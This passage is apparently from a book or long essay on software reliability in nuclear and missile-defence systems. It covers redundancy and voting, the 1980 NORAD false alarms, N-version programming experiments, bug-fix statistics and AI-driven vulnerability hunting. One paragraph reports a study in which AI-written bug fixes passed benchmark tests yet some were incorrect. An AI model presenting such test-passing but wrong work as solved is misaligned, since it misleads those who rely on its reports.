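Suppose three computers perform the same calculation, and a voter passes on any answer that at least two of them give. Let R be the probability that each computer works throughout some period. All three work with probability R³. Exactly two work with probability 3R²(1 − R), since any one of the three could fail. The probability that at least two work is the sum of these, 3R² − 2R³. When R is 0.99, this is about 0.9997, so voting cuts the chance of failure from 0.01 to about 0.0003.

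Three voting computers are more reliable than one only if R is above 0.5, and below that they are less reliable. If the computers fail at a constant rate and are never repaired, R eventually falls below 0.5, and a voting set of three lasts on average only five-sixths as long as a single computer. Voting without repair is therefore useful on short missions but poorly suited to a satellite that must work for decades.

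The formula also assumes that the voter never fails and that the computers fail independently. In practice some failures are common-cause failures, in which one event disables several components. If 5 per cent of each computer's failures come from events that disable all three, the probability of such a failure is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005, and voting does not reduce it.

| Arrangement | Chance of failure if all failures are independent | Chance of failure if 5% are common-cause |
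|---|---|---|
| One computer | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Three with a majority vote | 0.0003 | 0.0008 |
| Five with a majority vote | 0.00001 | 0.0005 |

If failures are independent, going from three computers to five cuts the system's chance of failure by a factor of thirty. If a small share of failures have a common cause, the same change cuts it by only about a third, and no number of extra computers can bring it below 0.0005. If each of three computers had a 1 per cent chance per year of wrongly ordering a launch, the chance of the set doing so, even with voting, would be nearly forty times the earlier limit of 2 in 100,000 a year. The 1 per cent is deliberately pessimistic, because most broken computers stop or produce nonsense rather than a valid order.

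A shared power supply is a common cause of failure. GAO reported in 1981 that NORAD urgently needed a supply that would survive interruptions, and GAO (1985) testified that the command centre still did not have one. War adds other common causes. When the United States exploded a nuclear weapon high above the Pacific in 1962, the radiation it left in space disabled several satellites. An attacker could do this deliberately, and if a defence used identical satellites, they would all have the same weaknesses.

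### The chip at NORAD

The false alarms of June 1980 show that a single failed part can have a large effect. At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. SAC told its bomber crews to start their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert at SAC lasted about half an hour.

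Investigators traced the false numbers to an integrated circuit in a communications multiplexer, a small computer that put NORAD's warning data into messages and sent them to the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent test messages to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as an attack report, but with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles. According to Hart and Goldwater, the faulty circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s and also varied which command post received them. A count of 000 could become 002 or 200, which turned a line check into a report of an attack.

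Borning found that NORAD's messages also used none of the standard checks for corruption, in which the sending computer calculates a number from a message's contents and attaches it, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation to see whether the numbers match. But such a check would not have been enough if the multiplexer had calculated the number after corrupting the message, because the numbers would still have matched. NORAD had to compare the multiplexer's output with its input.

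Officers quickly doubted the warning because SAC and the Pentagon received some satellite and radar data directly rather than through the multiplexer, and those data showed no missiles. The missile counts also followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and never showed the false missiles. This helped to expose the error, but it also meant that NORAD's officers could not see what their system was sending to everyone else.

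Technicians then changed the program to recognise the fault if it happened again. NORAD kept the equipment in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the error, which recurred on 6 June. The new code failed to stop the false data, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. Afterwards it changed the format of the test messages, added a program to track each message as it was prepared, and installed a screen that showed what it was sending out. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

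It is less certain that the chip wore out. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes the false warnings partly to "worn out computer chips", but also reports that Brown told Carter NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. Hart and Goldwater's report lists four analyses of tarnish on the chip's pins, all of which concluded that tarnish had not caused the malfunction. Engineers agreed on which part had failed, but the published reports do not explain why.

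GAO's 1981 report blamed insufficient software checks of outgoing messages, while its 1985 testimony blamed the chip and lax test procedures. These explanations are compatible, because the chip produced the wrong digits and the message design made them appear as missiles. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought that officials blamed a 46-cent part to avoid admitting faults in the organisation and its design. He has a point, since some cheap part will fail in any large system, and its designers should expect that.

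Hart and Goldwater were satisfied that people had prevented any irreversible reaction. They were less sure what would happen if stray data came just before a real attack, when officers might still be looking for a computer fault. Repeated hardware errors could therefore contribute to a failure on demand, even though each looks like a false alarm.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The backup computer at NORAD was useful partly because it differed from the main one. Two computers with identical software would have processed the same input in the same way, so a bug would have affected both. Eckhardt and colleagues (1991) point out in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that duplication works for hardware because physical wear affects separate parts independently. That reasoning does not establish that duplication also works for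 design mistakes.

N-version programming is an attempt to give software the benefit that hardware gets from duplication. Several teams write the program separately from one specification, and a voter compares the results. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million. By the 1980s the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and engineers had proposed similar arrangements for nuclear reactors. But nobody had rigorously tested the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

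In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption using a program for a simple anti-missile system, based on a problem from an aerospace company. The program read up to 100 radar points, checked fifteen conditions about their geometry, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine each wrote a version in Pascal, under instructions not to discuss the work with one another.

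Each student got fifteen sets of sample data for debugging. To be accepted, a program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Each program got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same bugs from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 accepted versions on a million random inputs and compared their output with that of another program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of the 241 results for an input was wrong, even if the launch decision was right.

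Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. The worst failed 9,656 times. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if the programs had failed independently. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

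Many of the joint failures involved versions from both universities, so habits the students learned from shared teachers do not fully explain them. Version 7, from Virginia, failed on 71 inputs, and versions 12 and 14, both from Irvine, also failed on all 71. If the three had failed independently, the chance of at least one such triple failure in a million tests would have been about 1 in 24,000. These three were chosen with hindsight as an unlucky combination, but somebody who bought three versions would have had no way to know beforehand which ones would fail together.

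Some of the shared bugs were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is fine in exact mathematics but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay in a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. About half of the 45 bugs found involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson, who found them, did not blame the specification, because earlier researchers had already used it and removed its ambiguities.

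Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment had limits. Most of the programmers had less than a year's work experience, although the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several bugs with others. The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for every application, and they suggested postponing the use of N-version programming in life-critical systems until there was more evidence. The experiment used one carefully corrected specification, so its result looks optimistic for a defence system. If a defence system's specification were wrong about the enemy, all the versions could follow it correctly and fail together.

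### Why programmers make the same mistakes

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had offered an explanation a year earlier, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). They suggested that some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers who work in complete isolation are more likely to fail on the same ones.

For each input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the failure rate of a typical version. The probability that two separately written versions both fail is the average of θ², which equals p² plus the variance of θ. If failures were independent, this probability would be p², which is possible only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure.

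Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and a tenth of all versions fail on each hard input, while no version fails on the others. A typical version then fails on one input in 1,000. Two versions written by programmers who never spoke to each other will both fail on one input in 10,000, because 1 per cent of inputs are hard and both versions fail on a hundredth of those. That is a hundred times the rate of one in a million that would apply if their failures were independent.

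This fits the reports of Knight and Leveson's students, who gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had caused the most difficulty. Knight and Leveson also considered the possibility that compilers and tests catch ordinary slips more easily, so the mistakes that remain tend to be shared misconceptions. If so, more testing would improve each version but increase the share of its remaining bugs that also appear in the others.

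### What different versions can still do

Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped introduce N-version programming in the 1970s, and other supporters of the method objected that the students in the experiment had worked without a disciplined development process and that their programs had not been tested enough. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some critics of describing their work inaccurately. They had never claimed that different versions were useless, only that the benefit might be smaller than the theory predicted.

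Their own data support a fairly favourable view. On average, a single version failed on about 700 of the million tests, and a pair with one version from each university failed together on only 11. That is some thirty times more often than independence would predict, but still more than sixty times better than relying on one program.

Different methods might do better still. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989), extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that deliberately use different approaches. If the inputs that are hard with one approach tend to be easy with the other, two versions could even fail together less often than independent ones would. Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that programmers could perhaps learn from hardware designers, who look for shared weaknesses and redesign the parts to remove them rather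 than leaving diversity to chance.

These benefits are hard to measure when failures have to be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need. An owner could therefore have good reason to think that two versions are more reliable than one but be unable to say by how much.

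The A310 and the railway signals around Gothenburg avoid part of the problem because they have a safe response when their two programs disagree. The aircraft's system disconnects and backup procedures take over, while the signals turn red. National defence has no equivalent, because refusing to launch is safe only when there is no attack. Suppose each of two versions has a 1 per cent chance of reporting an attack that isn't there and a 1 per cent chance of missing a real one. If their errors are independent and both versions must agree before a launch, the chance of a false launch falls to 0.01 per cent, but the chance of a missed attack rises to nearly 2 per cent.

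Cost used to be another obstacle, as N versions cost roughly N times as much to write as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that large language models have made programs so much cheaper that people have started generating many versions from one specification. Knight and Leveson's question of whether versions fail independently still applies. It would be unwise to assume that they do, because versions from a single model may well have more in common than the work of 27 students.

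### The backup that delayed the shuttle

The space shuttle's designers used both kinds of duplication. Four primary computers ran identical software and compared their results, which protected against a broken computer but not against a bug. A fifth computer therefore ran a backup program written by a different contractor. On 10 April 1981, about twenty minutes before the shuttle's first planned launch, the backup failed to synchronise with the other four.

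John Garman, who worked on the shuttle's software at NASA, explained the problem in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981). To be ready to take over, the backup had to read the sensor data that the primary computers requested, and this depended on the data arriving at predictable times. A timing bug in the primary software had made some requests start one cycle too early. The data no longer matched the timing the backup expected, so it ignored them. The four primary computers still agreed with one another because they had all taken their time from the same source.

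The bug had only about a 1 in 67 chance of appearing each time the crew or technicians started the primary computers. Programmers had introduced it through small changes over the previous two years. NASA restarted the computers, and the shuttle flew two days later. The backup had not broken, and it had revealed a mistake in the primary software. But the problem came entirely from coordinating the computers, which a shuttle with one computer would not have had to do. Code for coordination and recovery also tends to run rarely, so its bugs can stay hidden for a long time.

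The Eastport Study Group saw a similar danger in SDI and recommended a design whose parts depended less on tight coordination. It expected this to make the system simpler and more robust. The advice is sound and would limit the spread of failures like the one at NORAD, but it would not help if hundreds of loosely connected satellites carried the same bug.

### How much hardware wear matters

McCarthy was more optimistic about the record. In his *Statement on SDI*, he claimed that publicised software failures were very few compared with hardware failures, including in the shuttle programme, and that computers accounted for only a small part of the hardware failures. He inferred that software had not been the main difficulty in earlier projects, and that if it turned out to be critical for SDI, the builders would have plenty of room to spend more time and money on it.

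He admitted that these were impressions from reading newspapers, and proposed a proper survey of what had caused failures, delays and extra costs in earlier systems. That was the right thing to ask for, but whoever carried it out would still have to decide how to classify the failures. Someone who blamed the chip would class the NORAD alarms as a hardware failure, while someone who followed GAO's 1981 report would class them as a design failure. Newspapers mostly reported on the chip. NORAD could not have supplied good figures either, because nobody had kept records before June 1980. Its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year.

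McCarthy's comparison also has little bearing on a system that uses duplication. Suppose hardware has a 0.01 chance of failing during a mission and software a 0.001 chance, so hardware failures are ten times as common. With three computers and independent hardware failures, the hardware figure falls to 0.0003. The software figure stays at 0.001 because all three run the same program. Software is then more than three times as likely as hardware to cause a failure. As engineers get better at dealing with worn parts, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from design.

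Premise 1 is true in that some components of any large defence system will certainly fail. But a failed component need not make the whole system fail, and engineers know how to keep random wear from doing so, provided they can detect and replace bad parts. Processors that err silently make detection harder but not impossible. Wear alone is therefore a weak reason to reject complete authority. Common-cause failures are a better reason, because they limit reliability however many computers are added, and an enemy can cause them on purpose, so Parnas was right to worry more about enemy action than about wear.

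## Why correcting bugs brings smaller and smaller gains

Extra computers don't help against a bug that all of them share, so somebody has to find and correct it. Premise 2 is that this work brings diminishing returns and never ends. Whether that is true depends mainly on how often different bugs cause failures and how often the corrections are wrong.

### Frequent bugs show themselves first

Reliability growth is the improvement in a program's reliability as programmers find and correct its bugs. Suppose a new program fails once an hour on average, and each correction halves the failure rate. After ten corrections the program fails about once in six weeks, and after twenty about once in 120 years. The first correction prevents a failure every two hours, while the twentieth prevents one every 120 years. The programmers would then have to run the program for more than a century, on average,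 to see the next failure.

Halving is a simplification, but something like it happens in practice. *Software reliability* describes an experiment in which researchers ran a program repeatedly on newly generated inputs. The logarithm of the failure rate fell in nearly a straight line as they corrected more errors, so each correction removed roughly the same fraction of the remaining failures. The failure rates of individual errors also varied so widely that they ruled out many of the mathematical models then popular.

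Engineers use such models to predict future failures from past ones. Tandem Computers (1996) compared nine of them and got the best predictions from a simple exponential curve, in which new bugs are found more and more slowly. Such a curve can help a company decide whether to release a product next month, but it is much less useful for predicting failures over the next thousand years, because a curve that fits a few months of testing may not fit what happens later.

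### What IBM's customers reported

Edward Adams of IBM measured how much bugs differ in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984). He had failure reports from customers using nine of the company's most popular products, so he could study bugs that any one customer would almost never meet. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, reproduced his figures, which average as follows:

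| How often the bug causes a failure on one system | Share of bugs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| Once in 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| Once in 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| Once in 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| Once in 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| Once in 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| Once in 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| Once in 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

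The most frequent 1.4 per cent of the bugs caused more than half of the failures, while the rarest 61.6 per cent caused only 2.9 per cent. The pattern varied little across the nine products, which included an operating system, a database and a Cobol compiler. In each, the rarest class contained between 31 and 35 per cent of the bugs.

IBM sent its customers fixes that they could install before a bug caused them trouble. Adams concluded that most of the benefit came from removing a small number of frequent bugs, which customers found early in a product's life. For most bugs found after the code had accumulated hundreds of months of use, he thought a typical customer would do better to wait for a failure and then install the fix. Preparing and installing fixes cost money, and a fix could introduce new errors.

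This advice is good for a bank, but nobody could follow it with a system that controls nuclear weapons, where the first failure might be catastrophic. Rare bugs also matter more in such a system. Suppose a defence program had 1,000 bugs with the same distribution as IBM's, and its makers corrected all except the 334 in the rarest class. The program would still fail about once in 15 years. If only one in a thousand of those failures were a false launch, the risk would be about 7 in 100,000 a year, more than three times the limit of 2 in 100,000 worked out earlier. The real risk could be higher, since IBM's records contain only bugs that customers had already encountered.

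Cobb and Mills drew a more hopeful lesson from the same data. They recommended testing a program the way its users will use it, so that testers first find the bugs that cause the most frequent failures. They calculated that this is 21 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures as tests designed to cover every path through the code. The method suits a product whose operational profile (the inputs it receives in use and how often it receives each) is well known. Nobody knows the operational profile of defence software in a future war, and testing for frequent failures leaves in place the bugs that cause rare ones.

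Cobb and Mills also denied that leftover bugs are inevitable. Their best example was IBM's Wheelwriter, an electronic typewriter with 63,000 lines of code. Millions of people had used it over more than six years, and none had reported a software failure. Its programmers had checked their code by logical argument, similar to a mathematical proof, instead of relying on debugging. This is evidence that a careful team can do much better than the usual standard. But a typewriter does the same few things for everyone, and its users tested it millions of times a day. For systems of 100,000 lines, Cobb and Mills proposed a goal they called modest. Under it, users would detect no failure in more than half of such systems during their whole lives, but nearly half could fail at least once.

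### A worst case for the bugs that remain

Nobody can list the bugs still hidden in a program, but it is possible to calculate an upper limit on how often they can be expected to cause failures. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield assumed that a bug causes failures at an average rate of r per year and that programmers remove it after the first failure. The chance that the bug is still hidden after t years of use is then e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718, so its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is r × e^(−rt).

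After ten years of use, a bug that would cause a failure every year contributes only 0.00005 failures a year, because somebody has almost certainly found it. A bug that would cause a failure every 1,000 years is probably still there, but it contributes only about 0.001 failures a year. The bug that contributes the most, at 0.037 failures a year, is one that would cause a failure every ten years.

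For any t, the derivative of r × e^(−rt) with respect to r is e^(−rt) × (1 − rt), which is zero when r = 1/t. A bug's contribution reaches its maximum there, 1/(e·t), so N bugs together can contribute at most N/(e·t).

If 1,000 bugs are to cause no more than 2 failures per 100,000 years, t must be at least 1,000 ÷ (2.718 × 0.00002), or about 18 million system-years. A thousand identical systems would take 18,000 years to accumulate that much use, and a country has only one national defence. This calculation assumes that every bug could cause a false launch. If only ten of them could, 184,000 system-years would be enough, but the owner would need to know that there were only ten.

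These figures describe the worst case and are not forecasts. A program reaches the bound only if all its bugs have the same failure rate and that rate is 1/t. Bishop and Bloomfield calculated that if the rates were spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound would be about four times too high. They expected it to be less than ten times too high for most real software, and even a tenfold reduction leaves 1.8 million system-years. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, derived a less pessimistic bound.

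On IBM's figures, a program with 1,000 bugs distributed as in Adams's table would meet the limit much sooner, after about 41,000 system-years, because the table contains no bugs rarer than one failure in 5,000 years. The difference between 41,000 and 18 million comes entirely from rarer bugs that might exist. To use the lower figure, an owner would have to show that the program had none of these, and no realistic amount of use could show that.

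Bishop and Bloomfield compared their bound with several sets of real data. In one experiment, three versions of a program had 31 bugs between them, and most of the times between failures were longer than the bound. The only one that fell far short came from a bug introduced by a correction. The reliability of the software in Tropico-R telephone exchanges was sometimes more than ten times better than the bound, but it fell when engineers installed new exchanges, apparently because these used the software in new ways. For the telephone data, Bishop and Bloomfield estimated the total number of bugs as one and a half times the number already known, so the comparison was an easier test than a forecast would have been.

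The bound also depends on how people use and repair the program. If programmers need to see three failures before they can diagnose a bug, the bound triples, and the 18 million system-years become 55 million. If the system enters a new mode of use, such as war, its time running in peacetime, however long, does not lower the bound for bugs that only the new mode can trigger.

### When the fix is wrong

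Programmers also make mistakes when correcting earlier ones, as NORAD's technicians did between the two false alarms of June 1980. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. Depending on the system, at least 15 to 24 per cent of the sampled fixes were wrong and had affected users. About a quarter of the wrong fixes came from programmers who had never worked on the files concerned. For concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another, 39 per cent of fixes were wrong. Battle-management software would be full of concurrent code, since it has to track many targets at once on many computers.

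Some wrong fixes leave part of the old bug in place rather than adding a new one. Cobb and Mills made the more alarming claim that Adams had traced most failures at IBM to attempts to fix earlier ones. Their claim needs caution, because Adams, summarising his own paper, wrote only that fixes can cause additional problems.

In the 1970s László Belady and Meir Lehman studied successive releases of OS/360, IBM's mainframe operating system, and found that changes affected more and more of its parts. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the system's development, discussed their work in *The Mythical Man-Month*. He estimated that a fix has a 20 to 50 per cent chance of introducing another bug, and argued that repairs gradually destroy a program's structure until further fixes no longer improve it.

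If each fix removes one bug but adds b new ones on average, getting rid of N bugs takes N/(1 − b) fixes. With b at 0.2, a program with 1,000 bugs needs 1,250 fixes, and with b at 0.5 it needs 2,000. Once b reaches 1, each fix adds as many bugs as it removes, and the work never ends. Belady and Lehman observed, in effect, that b rises as a program ages unless programmers spend time tidying its structure.

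For rare bugs, the break-even point is much lower. An average bug in Adams's table causes a failure about once in 118 years, so it causes about forty times as many failures as a bug that causes one in 5,000 years. If more than about 2.4 per cent of fixes add a bug of average frequency, correcting the 5,000-year bugs makes the program fail more often. Testing a fix before release raises this threshold, because it catches new bugs that quickly cause failures. And a rare bug that could start a war would be worth correcting even if the fix led to some minor failures. But the calculation shows why a company might sensibly leave a bug alone, and why "keep fixing until nothing is left" is poor advice.

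A new bug also has no record of harmless use. Bishop and Bloomfield's formula counts its use only from the moment the programmer makes the faulty change. For that single bug, the bound takes about 18,000 system-years to fall to 2 in 100,000 a year. They argued that this hardly matters in the long run, because the new bug eventually builds up as much use as the one it replaced. That is fair for a program that people stop changing, but a defence program that received new code every few months, to keep up with an enemy's new weapons, would never go unchanged long enough for the argument to apply.

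AI systems now write many bug fixes, but passing tests has proved an unreliable sign that a fix is correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined AI-written fixes that had passed the tests used by a popular benchmark. The fixes were for real problems in open-source Python programs. About 8 per cent failed the developers' complete test suites, and nearly 30 per cent behaved differently from the developers' own fixes, though many of the differences were harmless. The AI systems studied are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But a wrong fix that passes its tests is hard to catch, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

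### AI systems that search old code

In all these calculations, programmers learn of a bug by waiting for it to cause a failure. Reviewers and automatic testing tools have always found some bugs without waiting for a failure, but they are slow or find only certain kinds. In 2026, AI systems began to find bugs in large numbers, mostly security vulnerabilities, which are bugs an attacker could exploit.

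The AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving selected organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for bugs. Anthropic announced that the model had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automatic tests had run the faulty line of FFmpeg's code five million times without catching the bug. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a later search of 25 projects, which found two conflicting settings that had gone unnoticed for 21 years. One required users to prove their identity with a certificate, and the other silently switched the check off.

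Most of the findings are still unconfirmed. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a public dashboard, and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives those for May.

| Number of findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates produced by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
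| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they had reviewed by November, but that rate may apply only to the most promising candidates. Help Net Security reported that Echo, a software security company, thought the first 1,900 were unlikely to be a random sample. Anthropic also counts a finding as valid when somebody has already reported the bug or when the maintainers do not intend to fix it. More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without any outside check.

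Maintainers were sometimes less impressed than the reviewers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines 34 published reports about curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. The curl developers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and had yet to judge nine. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it is not neutral, but other evidence supports its doubts about severity. Help Net Security reports that only one of eight early findings the model had rated critical kept that rating after independent scoring. To exploit one of the others, an attacker would already need a privileged internal password. How dangerous a bug is depends on how people install and use the program, which is hard to tell from the code alone.

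Fixing bugs has been much slower than finding them. Between May and November, the list of candidate bugs grew by nearly 15,000 and the number of patches by 532. In May, Anthropic had already identified the bottleneck as the people needed to check and report bugs and to design and distribute patches. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from receiving about nine security messages a month to roughly 70. A government could hire more people for its own defence software, but each hurried fix would carry the risk that Yin and colleagues measured.

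### Whether the supply of bugs is running out

The totals don't show discoveries of bugs in old programs becoming rarer, as they eventually would if the stock of bugs were limited and the search good enough. Anthropic's list grew by about 3,100 candidates between late May and early September, then by about 11,800 in the next eight weeks. This comparison is rough because the company updates its public records in occasional batches. It also kept adding projects, and by November it had sent reports to 680, up from 281 in May. The rate of discovery within each program could therefore be falling even as the total rises.

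Duplicates may be a better indication of how many bugs remain. When separate searchers keep finding the same bugs, there may not be many left. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Suppose two people each find 100 bugs in a program, and 50 of them are the same. The second person found half of the first person's bugs, so they may have found half of all the bugs, which would make the total about 200.

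The estimate works only if the two searches are independent, but many people now search with the same AI models. In May Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were using the same tools and reporting the same bugs. Their reports overlap for much the same reason that the 27 student programs failed on the same inputs. If two searchers both miss a difficult kind of bug, their findings will overlap more, and the estimate of how many bugs remain will be too low.

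curl is one program where the supply may really be shrinking. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, checked five findings that Mythos Preview had called confirmed. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, only one minor vulnerability was left after hours of work. Such a small yield could mean that few serious bugs remain in curl, or only that this model cannot see the others.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that an AI model had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. The following month Firefox's maker, Mozilla, released a version that fixed 271 more, found by a newer model, Mythos Preview. An estimate of the remaining bugs based on the earlier search would have been far too low. Mozilla nevertheless concluded optimistically that bugs are finite and that developers could now hope to find them all.

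Mozilla could be right about the kinds of bug that these models recognise, and for those bugs premise 2 is weaker than it was in 1985. Adams's table and Bishop and Bloomfield's bound describe how long people must wait for bugs to cause failures. A model that reads the code doesn't have to wait, so it may find in an afternoon a bug that would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. The gains from correcting bugs had shrunk for decades, then suddenly increased, and they could increase again with each better model.

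But the same discoveries also support the premise. Decades of use, review and automatic testing had left serious bugs in some of the most carefully examined programs in the world. Their developers could not have known that from the falling number of reports, which depended on how people were searching as well as on how many bugs there were. The owner of a defence system would likewise not know whether serious bugs remained after the next search found none. According to TechRadar, Anthropic itself argues that hunting for individual vulnerabilities never guarantees security, and recommends reducing the amount of code that an attacker can reach.

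Many of the vulnerabilities on Anthropic's list are also of a kind that is easier for a machine to find. A program that writes outside its allotted memory is wrong whatever its purpose, so a model can detect the mistake without being told what the program is for. But code that rests on a mistaken assumption about how enemy decoys will behave looks correct. To find the mistake, a reviewer, human or AI, would have to know something about the enemy that the programmers did not. The correction would also have to arrive before the attack, which the one for the Patriot battery at Dhahran did not.

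## Code that runs only during an attack

Programmers mostly check a program by running it, so code for a rare emergency goes mostly unchecked unless somebody sets up the emergency or something like it. According to Premise 3, a defence system's most important code runs only in an attack, and nobody can imitate an attack well enough to check that code.

### Why nobody tests every path

A code path is one sequence of instructions that a program can follow from input to output. Each yes-or-no decision, or branch, can double the number of paths. A program with 40 independent branches in a row has 2^40 paths, or about 1.1 trillion, so a machine running 1,000 tests a second would need about 35 years to try them all.

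Even very simple programs can have too many inputs to test one by one. The Office of Technology Assessment cited a calculation by the computer scientist John Shore that testing a pocket calculator on every pair of eight-digit numbers it could add would take about 1.3 billion years at one test a second. The figure is right if either number can be negative, which gives about 40 quadrillion pairs. A computer that checked a billion pairs a second could finish in about fifteen months, but if the calculator added three numbers, the same computer would need about 250 million years.

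Testers therefore choose a small number of tests and measure their coverage, the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that the tests exercise. Two tests can cover every branch of the 40-branch program if one takes the "yes" side each time and the other takes the "no" side. Neither test would find a bug that appears only after a "yes" at the third branch and a "no" at the seventeenth.

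Testing is also less hopeless than the trillion paths make it seem. If every bug depended on just two branches, nine well-chosen tests could cover all four combinations of answers at every pair of branches. Bugs that depend on many conditions at once need many more tests, but the number of paths alone is a weak argument against testing. It matters more whether the testers have thought of the conditions that cause a failure.

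| Measure | What the tests must do | A bug that can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every instruction at least once | One that appears only when the program skips an optional step |
| Branch coverage | Take every decision both ways | One that needs a particular combination of decisions |
| Condition coverage | Make each condition within a decision both true and false | One in a branch that the decision as a whole never takes |

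To see how the last row can happen, suppose a program fires only when an object is both fast and descending. If it is tested with a fast, climbing object and a slow, descending one, each condition is true in one test and false in the other, but the program fires at neither object, so the firing code never runs. Aviation regulators close this gap for the most critical software by requiring tests to show that each condition can change the decision by itself.

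All these measures count whether a line of code has run, but not which values it ran with, so a test set can reach 100 per cent without ever making a counter overflow. They also count only code that exists, so they will not reveal a rule that the programmers forgot to write.

### Error handlers that nobody had tried

Emergency code seems to get less attention than other code. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 randomly chosen user-reported failures in five systems for storing and processing data across many computers. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost service or data. In 92 per cent of the catastrophic cases, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly.

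Some of the error handlers, the code that responds when something goes wrong, were empty. Others contained a note such as "TODO", a programmer's reminder to finish the code later. According to a letter in ACM Queue, one of these unfinished handlers brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines. The researchers' later article under the same title, *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2015), describes a program that searches for such handlers without running the code. The program found 143 new bugs and bad practices, which the systems' developers fixed or confirmed.

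Heavy daily use had presumably exposed most of the bugs in these systems' ordinary code, and a defence system's attack code would get no such use. But Yuan and colleagues also concluded that the programmers could have prevented most of the catastrophic failures with simple tests of the error handlers, which they had neglected to run.

Some companies now test error-handling code by causing real errors on purpose. Netflix has been shutting down its own servers at random since about 2010 to check that the rest of its system keeps working. The owner of a defence network could likewise switch off satellites and cut communication links in peacetime. Such tests would show how the network handles damage, but much less about how it handles an enemy's missiles and decoys.

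### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

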